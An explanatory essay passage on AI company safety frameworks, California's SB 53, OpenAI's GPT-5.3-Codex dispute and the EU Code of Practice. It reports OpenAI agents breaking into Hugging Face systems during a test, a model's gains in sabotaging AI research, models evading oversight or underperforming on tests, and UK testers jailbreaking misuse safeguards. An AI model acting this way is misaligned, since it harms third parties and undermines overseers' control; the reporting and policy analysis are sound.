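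Some of the additions are more useful to an assessor. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and anyone can check whether it appears. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. People within Anthropic's own governance decide whether a report meets those two conditions.

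### How much the scores can show

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores are natural for a young field. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents. AI developers have no comparable record from which to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, and any precise figure might be little better than a guess. The criteria are therefore hard to meet in risk analysis, where even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 per cent.

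The comparison seems fairer on governance. A company can appoint a risk officer, give auditors access or protect employees who report problems without decades of AI accidents to learn from. The ceiling of 75 per cent shows that companies have already written down good versions of most such practices. Inexperience is a poor excuse for low scores, since Amazon and Microsoft have long-established corporate governance but their frameworks scored only 21 and 25 per cent on this part.

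The comparison with other industries also lacks a baseline. SaferAI did not score an airline or a nuclear operator on the 65 criteria, so nobody knows what a well-run one would get for its public documents. It would probably score above 34 per cent but might fall well short of 100. The study can show that Anthropic's framework contains more of the listed practices than Cohere's, but not how far either framework is from those used in aviation.

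The ranking also depends on the weights. Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on risk identification and risk analysis, but Anthropic leads overall because it is 14 points ahead on governance. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent, with the other three parts sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

A larger limitation is that the study scores what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company that makes firm promises and ignores them can outscore one that has careful procedures and says little about them. The criteria also don't test whether a procedure is effective. A company can earn credit for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for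 an outside auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. Wang and colleagues at least looked for published evidence of action.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven broad criteria, graded from A to F, but does not apply them to any company. Graders using a criterion such as robustness have to decide what counts as robust, and they may well disagree. SaferAI's narrower criteria leave less room for disagreement but require many more decisions about weights.

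The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, covers much more than frameworks. The Winter 2025 edition has 33 indicators in six areas of company practice. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, as does another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, which gives them 20 and 5 per cent. SaferAI puts Meta ahead, by 21 per cent to 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail, while the other two assessments also give credit for work such as safety research and model cards. A one-point lead is too small to establish that Meta has the better framework, but the disagreement shows how much Google DeepMind's advantage in the other two assessments depends on work outside its framework.

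Anthropic's score, the highest in the comparison, is for a version of its policy that is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues updated their scores when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, but for Anthropic they scored version 2.2, from May 2025. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0 and four later ones, the latest being version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026. Anthropic keeps dated copies of its old versions online, most with the changes marked, so they are easy to compare.

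The change that upset critics most, to Anthropic's policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, would barely affect its total. That policy accounts for 3.25 per cent of the overall score, and version 2.2 earned half marks for it. If Anthropic lost those marks and nothing else changed, its score would fall by about 1.6 percentage points, roughly to OpenAI's level.

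## OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the biggest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Since January 2026, a developer that breaks a promise in its framework can face a civil penalty. By 10 February, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Much of the argument was about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the next column.

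### What the law requires

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill stricter than SB 53 and asked a group of experts for advice. They based their recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle of "trust but verify", and SB 53 was an attempt to carry out those recommendations. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower than the vetoed bill, with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

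AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the act, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model does not need a framework, but it must publish a basic report on each new model and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.

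SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It counts only incidents with certain causes. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step seems to fall outside this part of the definition.

Each large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The act doesn't set the thresholds. The company must describe how it approaches "incorporating" national and international standards and industry best practice, but it doesn't have to meet any of them. OpenAI now covers this in little more than a sentence, listing ISO 42001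 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among the standards that inform its approach.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. The act doesn't require the company to publish the change before acting on it, so the company could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. A court might hold the company to the previously published version in the meantime, but the act doesn't settle this.

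Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over these violations. The penalty for each depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in this group.

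The state receives some evidence that the public doesn't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The act also protects employees who work on such risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But it gives no state body the power to inspect a company's systems or test its models, so verification depends heavily on what companies and their employees disclose.

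### One row of a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A table lists each threshold with its risk and the safeguards OpenAI expects to need. The row for High cyber capability reads roughly as follows.

| Column | Content |
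|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| Associated risk | Malicious users could carry out many more attacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
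| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Misalignment here means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, rather than helping a user who has bad ones. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction.

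OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". However, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High and was "activating the associated safeguards".

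OpenAI did not activate all of the safeguards. In a note near the end of the safeguards section, it wrote that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in a future version.

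The Midas Project read the row literally, as requiring misalignment safeguards when a model with High cyber capability is deployed internally at large scale. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this interpretation wrong and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

### Which reading fits

The best argument for OpenAI's reading is the purpose of the safeguard. Only one risk in the row involves a model acting on its own, and OpenAI describes that risk as arising in conjunction with long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a given deployment. If a model can't operate for long without a human, a safeguard against that has little to prevent. The column is also headed "guidelines", which suggests some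 room for judgement.

But the safeguards column has its own condition, the scale of internal deployment. OpenAI could easily have added autonomy to that column and didn't. The entry also begins with the word "require", regardless of the heading above it.

Another table in the framework covers capabilities that OpenAI is still researching. Its entry for long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. This seems to support the Midas Project, since the entry doesn't require OpenAI to find autonomy first, whereas the entry for models that undermine their safeguards refers to a "discovered" capability or propensity. The autonomy entry might still mean that OpenAI will require a report only once a model also has long-range autonomy. Read literally, the requirement would have applied since July 2025, when OpenAI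 released ChatGPT agent, its first system with High biological capability. OpenAI therefore either overlooked a broad requirement for months or assumed a condition that it hadn't written down.

OpenAI's list of arguments that a safeguards report could include is harder to reconcile with its position. One argument on the list, against misalignment risk, is that the model lacks the ability to carry out tasks autonomously. The framework therefore already allowed for OpenAI's defence, but as part of the report that the company said it didn't need, where it would have had to set out its evidence, state any limitations and assess the remaining risk.

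The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, although OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or changed its plan before the release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's case, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

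### Whether the model could act on its own

On OpenAI's reading, the deciding question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it, citing substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had neither a robust test nor a defined threshold for long-range autonomy.

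The other results in the card are mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The federal centre CAISI found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders to disrupt an attack. The model also solved none of the challenges in a harder test by the security company Irregular, where it had to plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

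The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out the level of autonomy that would require the safeguards, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI handled doubt inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated a lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as enough to avoid the safeguards, even though its tests for autonomy were weaker.

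Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research in short exercises than any model it had tested before, although the model rarely acted covertly. OpenAI's safety argument depended largely on what the model was unable to do, and Apollo noted that such gains in sabotage ability may reduce confidence in arguments of that kind.

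If the clause did apply, there is much less doubt that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, though it also said the monitoring suggested a low tendency towards misalignment.

The rest of the row would be much harder to enforce. It requires OpenAI to have misuse safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a single message to get past those safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on about 78 per cent of a set of prohibited cyber requests. OpenAI's own testers found six messages that worked across all their example requests. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because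 its monitoring might catch people who got through. That may be reasonable, but the framework contains no figure for "sufficiently", so it's hard to see what result would have shown that OpenAI had broken this promise.

### What the Attorney General could do

A case against OpenAI would first have to establish that SB 53 required the company to follow its Preparedness Framework in February 2026. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements, such as a mistaken claim to be in compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own rules could still have violated SB 53, though a court might consider the violation less severe.

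OpenAI may have had to publish an amended framework within 30 days if the system card's clarification changed what the framework required, but not if it only explained what the framework had always meant. The act contains no test for distinguishing a material change from a clarification.

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to explain a decision not to sue. If the Attorney General investigated and accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework, other companies might never learn that such a reading was acceptable.

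### A separate document for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as the company's framework for SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The two documents differ in several ways that matter for enforcement.

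| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| High cyber capability | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Called Tier 2; "appropriate" mitigations |
| Critical cyber capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Called Tier 3; don't deploy if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
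| Declared framework for SB 53 | No | Yes |

The new framework is broader in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters, and it includes the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework. It also has a section on losing control of a model, although OpenAI calls most of the levels there exploratory. But it drops the clause behind the February dispute and the pledge to halt development. OpenAI instead promises to keep risks within levels it decides are acceptable.

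Those two promises therefore appear to be voluntary again. They could still break the law if they are misleading, because SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. But proving that a company misled the public with a promise is harder than proving that it failed to do what its legal framework required.

Anthropic had taken a similar step just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher reports that it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She says the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company may want two documents so that it can publish ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. But the law then applies most directly to the less detailed document.

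### The Critical threshold

In July 2026, during an internal cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The article also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level.

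A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A single break-in can't establish that a model could get into "many" critical systems. It is better evidence for the second route, but someone would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, whether the attack was novel and how much of what the agents did was specified in their test instructions. OpenAI's framework doesn't define these terms.

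The incident bears more directly on the February argument because OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. By July, at least some of its models probably met the condition that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet. If so, its narrower reading of the clause would no longer have excused it from the safeguards. OpenAI could still argue that running agents in a test is not "large-scale internal deployment". The behaviour of later models also does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

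OpenAI treated the Critical question separately. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and listed this and the Hugging Face incident as two separate developments. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, and the rollout began two days later.

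The Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. In the framework, OpenAI also pledges to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August it was still working on the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also tightened its internal controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

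These were substantial measures, but pausing one training run may not amount to halting further development of a model. The pledge lasts only until OpenAI has written the missing standard, and OpenAI decides whether the standard is good enough. Releasing Astra was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had by then specified safeguards for the Critical level and found that they reduced the risk sufficiently. An outside assessor could check the dates and read what OpenAI published about the safeguards, but would have no independent standard for judging them.

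### Flexible rules and vague promises

The main argument for letting companies set their own safety standards is that nobody yet knows which standards are right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. The report treats the law as a first step and says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

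Three of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Dean Ball now works at OpenAI, another contributor at Anthropic, and a third at the Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses all three moves, and they don't make its argument wrong.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute somewhat supports the argument. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise because the framework and the system card were both public, and the card disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's tests and monitoring. Outsiders learned that a leading developer had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, which is useful information for anyone writing a rule about such autonomy.

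The same episode shows why a company might be less candid next time. OpenAI got into trouble over one of the more specific requirements in its framework, while its looser promise about misuse caused no comparable legal dispute. Suppose Larkfield promises to delay a release if its model breaks into three of ten test networks, and Morrow promises to take "appropriate measures". If both get that result and release the same model without delay, Larkfield has violated SB 53 and Morrow probably hasn't. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which can adopt any plan they like and change it as needed, so long as they follow it and are honest about it.

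Google's case, which Gallagher also describes, shows how hard it can be to enforce a loosely worded promise. In its framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. The improvement looks material in the ordinary sense, but Google never specified how large an increase would count, or on which test.

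Gallagher argues that outside audits alone wouldn't solve this, because an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied. She would prefer something like financial accounting, where an expert body under a public regulator writes the standards. Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescription, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards.

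His argument is stronger for the content of a safeguard than for the wording of a promise. California could let OpenAI choose its own threshold for long-range autonomy but require it to state the threshold, name the test and publish any change before releasing a model. Legislators wouldn't need to know the right threshold to require this, and it would have settled most of the February dispute before the release. It would probably also make companies more cautious about what they promised, so the state might need to set a minimum too, as Gallagher wants.

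Other governments are copying California's approach before the state has shown how well it works. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A New York official enforcing a clause like OpenAI's would face the same problem of interpretation, because the company would again have written the requirement. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A single national law would spare developers from tracking several state laws. If Congress copied California's approach to frameworks, the law would also judge each company nationwide against its own plan.

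## The EU Code of Practice as a published standard

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to test and protect them, but it describes this duty only in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil the duty in much more detail. Companies that don't sign the Code still have the duty.

### From a legal duty to a test

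The act's strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This means a risk specific to capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models that could do widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. The experts who chaired the drafting warned, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that this threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. They had written their chapter for about five to 15 companies.

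A company with such a model must test it, including with deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its risks. It must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Releasing the model under an open licence doesn't automatically exempt the developer, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

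The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes these duties more concrete. It sets out ten commitments, divided into measures and supported by technical appendices. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

Larkfield's promise of outside testing for cyberattack ability left four questions open. The Code answers three of them fairly specifically.

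| Question | Answer in the Code |
|---|---|
| How long should the test last? | Long enough to do it competently; at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods |
| How skilled should the testers be? | They need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field could show |
| Should they work with the safeguards off? | Yes, where appropriate, using the version with the fewest safeguards |
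| What result should delay a release? | Any result that makes the risk unacceptable under the company's own criteria |

Larkfield's afternoon with two consultants would clearly be too short, but it is harder to tell whether the consultants were independent. The Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, so an assessor would have to decide whether a single fee makes a consultant dependent.

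Signatories must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the time they release the model. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and include all test results that matter to that judgement. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the company's summary. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

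The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office could check whether a company met these deadlines without judging how dangerous the model was. The public usually couldn't, because the reports go to the authorities.

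### What signing gives a company

The AI Act lets companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the AI Office first has to assess whether the code covers the legal duties. If it had found this one inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

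The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. For signatories, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Signatories therefore know roughly what the regulator will look for.

However, Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. Suppose Larkfield signs and follows every measure, but its model poses a serious risk that nobody foresaw. The Commission could still find that Larkfield had failed to assess and reduce its risks. Larkfield also wouldn't automatically break the law by giving its testers 15 business days instead of 20. The Code offers 20 days as an example of a suitable period, and the legal question is whether Larkfield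 tested the model adequately.

A harmonised European standard, which is a technical standard that a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request, would offer stronger protection than the Code. A company that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator treats the company as complying with the legal duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that the Code doesn't give this presumption.

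The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would normally write such standards, but interface, a European think tank, notes that this can take years. The experts wrote the Code in eleven months to fill the gap. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models seems to have replaced it, and in September 2026 the Commission was still directing companies to the Code.

### Companies that haven't signed

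A company that stays out of the Code has to show that it complies with the AI Act by other adequate means. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects the company to send the AI Office a report on how it intends to comply. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the act.

The simplest way for the company to write this report would be to go through the Code measure by measure, noting where it does the same thing and explaining why its own method works as well where it does something different. Suppose Morrow hasn't signed and tests only with its own staff. It would have to explain how it makes up for the lack of outside testers, perhaps by letting the AI Office examine the model. Morrow has no duty to copy the Code, but the Code would probably still shape the discussion, because the AI Office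 has already accepted it as adequate and has no other published standard of similar detail.

### Company practice beside the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading AI companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. The passages help show whether the measures were new or described what companies already claimed to do. The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments, compared with ten in the final chapter, so a match with the draft doesn't establish a match with the final Code. Nor does it establish that a company does what its documents describe.

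Appendix 3.2 of the final Code requires state-of-the-art methods for eliciting a model's best performance in a test. These methods must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers give it poor instructions or too little time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practice of eight companies with this appendix. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could process in cyber tests. In some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic reported "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts.

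Five attempts reveal more about a model than one does, but an attacker might make 50. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 41 per cent in five attempts and 99.5 per cent in 50. Anthropic's practice therefore falls short of the Code because it doesn't link the number of attempts to a particular attacker. Five may be enough if the attacker needs weeks of laboratory work to tell a good answer from a bad one, but it is probably too few if a computer can check each answer in seconds. Anthropic could argue in its Model Report that five attempts are enough for a particular attacker, but the pass@5 score alone doesn't establish that.

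None of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's study promised outside evaluators that they could publish without interference. The Code prohibits signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators who study a model after its release, if the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories also can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so they have accepted limits that their own frameworks lacked.

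### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows a company to skip some duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This avoids needlessly repeating every test when the company releases a cheaper, weaker version of a model it has already assessed. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

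A reference model must have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the latter case, the company must have found the model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company also needs enough information about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a company has this information for its own models, and for any other model if it has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

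The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the models, or other reason, that suggests a material increase in risk.

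These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a lower score is better. Suppose Larkfield's reference model scores 60 on a test of finding software flaws and 45 on a test of exploiting them. A new model that scores 58 and 45 passes this condition. One that scores 40 and 60 fails because it is much better than the reference model at exploiting flaws, even though its average score is lower.

| Duty in the Code | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
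|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model during the full risk assessment | Falls away |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the model after release | Falls away |
| Update the Model Report every six months, for the company's most capable models | Falls away if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risks | Falls away |

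The company must still identify the risks, run its own tests and send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the new model qualifies for the exemption. But three of the four duties in the table give people who work for neither the company nor the AI Office some access to the model or the evidence. Without those three duties, the public may never find out that a company used the exemption or which benchmarks it chose.

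### How the comparison can fail

A benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score near the highest mark the test allows. Suppose a test has 100 questions, a few of them faulty, and both the reference model and the new model score 96. On a harder test, the reference model might score 20 and the new model 60. The new model would meet the benchmark condition on the easy test despite being far more capable.

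This is a realistic problem, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. The Code provides some protection by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and benchmarks that are relevant and at least state-of-the-art, a standard that a saturated test arguably fails. But it allows "light-weight" benchmarks, and the condition about other differences covers only those the company knows of or has reasonable grounds to suspect. A company that runs only the easy test may not learn of the difference.

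Capability scores are also weak evidence about some risks. The risk of humans losing control of a model depends partly on its tendency to evade oversight, which may be stronger in a slightly less capable model. Companies following the Code are supposed to consider such tendencies, but the benchmark comparison may not detect them.

The reference model may itself have been poorly assessed. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process. The AI Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to bring such models into compliance. Until then, a company can avoid outside testing of a new model by comparing it with an old one that nobody has yet had to assess to the act's standard. The old model's record in use is some evidence of safety, but it is little evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes or about attackers who haven't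 yet learned to use the model.

Small increases could also add up. The Code doesn't clearly prevent a model that qualified as similarly safe from serving as the reference for the next one, provided that the earlier model completed the rest of the assessment. If Larkfield compares each model with the one before and dismisses a gain of two points each time, the fifth new model could score ten points above the original without any of the five having needed outside testing. A sensible assessor would compare every model with the last one that outsiders had tested.

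If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped. The company's new model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless the company or the regulator decides its risk is unacceptable.

A company could avoid some of these problems by naming its benchmarks and reference model before it has the new model's results. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a sample safety framework based on the Code, with a section on similarly safe or safer models. A company could name its benchmarks and reference model in its own version of that section, so that the AI Office could see whether it had switched tests after an inconvenient result.

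### Companies define acceptable risk

The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria, much as it would set a risk tolerance in a voluntary framework. For four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the criteria must include tiers based on the model's capabilities, similar to capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached.

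These rules exclude some of the vaguest wording in company frameworks. For example, the exploratory levels for loss of control in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework don't seem to be measurable tiers. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more detail, so the public version isn't enough to show a breach.

Measurable tiers can still be far too lenient. Larkfield could set a tier at breaking into three of ten test networks, and Morrow could set one at nine of ten. Both companies could also estimate the resulting risk in words such as "moderate", because Samwald and colleagues don't require numerical estimates.

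Each company has to justify its criteria for acceptable risk to the AI Office and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. No clause in the Code allows a company to accept an otherwise unacceptable risk because a rival has done so, although a company could try to build that argument into its own criteria.

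The AI Office can also reject the justification. This is the main difference from SB 53, which gives California's Attorney General little basis for challenging whether a company's plan was good enough. Under the AI Act, the company has a separate legal duty to assess and reduce its risks, and an inadequate plan could breach that duty even if the company followed it fully. But the AI Office hasn't published a minimum standard for passing either. Until it decides some cases, companies can only guess how lenient a tier it will accept.

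### How the standard moves

Signatories must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" to test models and estimate risks, and their safety frameworks must also be state-of-the-art. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that the developers of these models accept as the best at a given time.

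The standard can therefore rise without anyone rewriting the Code. If researchers find a much better way to detect when a model deliberately does badly in a test, Larkfield's older method, which met the standard in March, might fall short by September. If the discovery suggests that an earlier assessment was materially wrong, Larkfield has to update the Model Report for a model it has already released.

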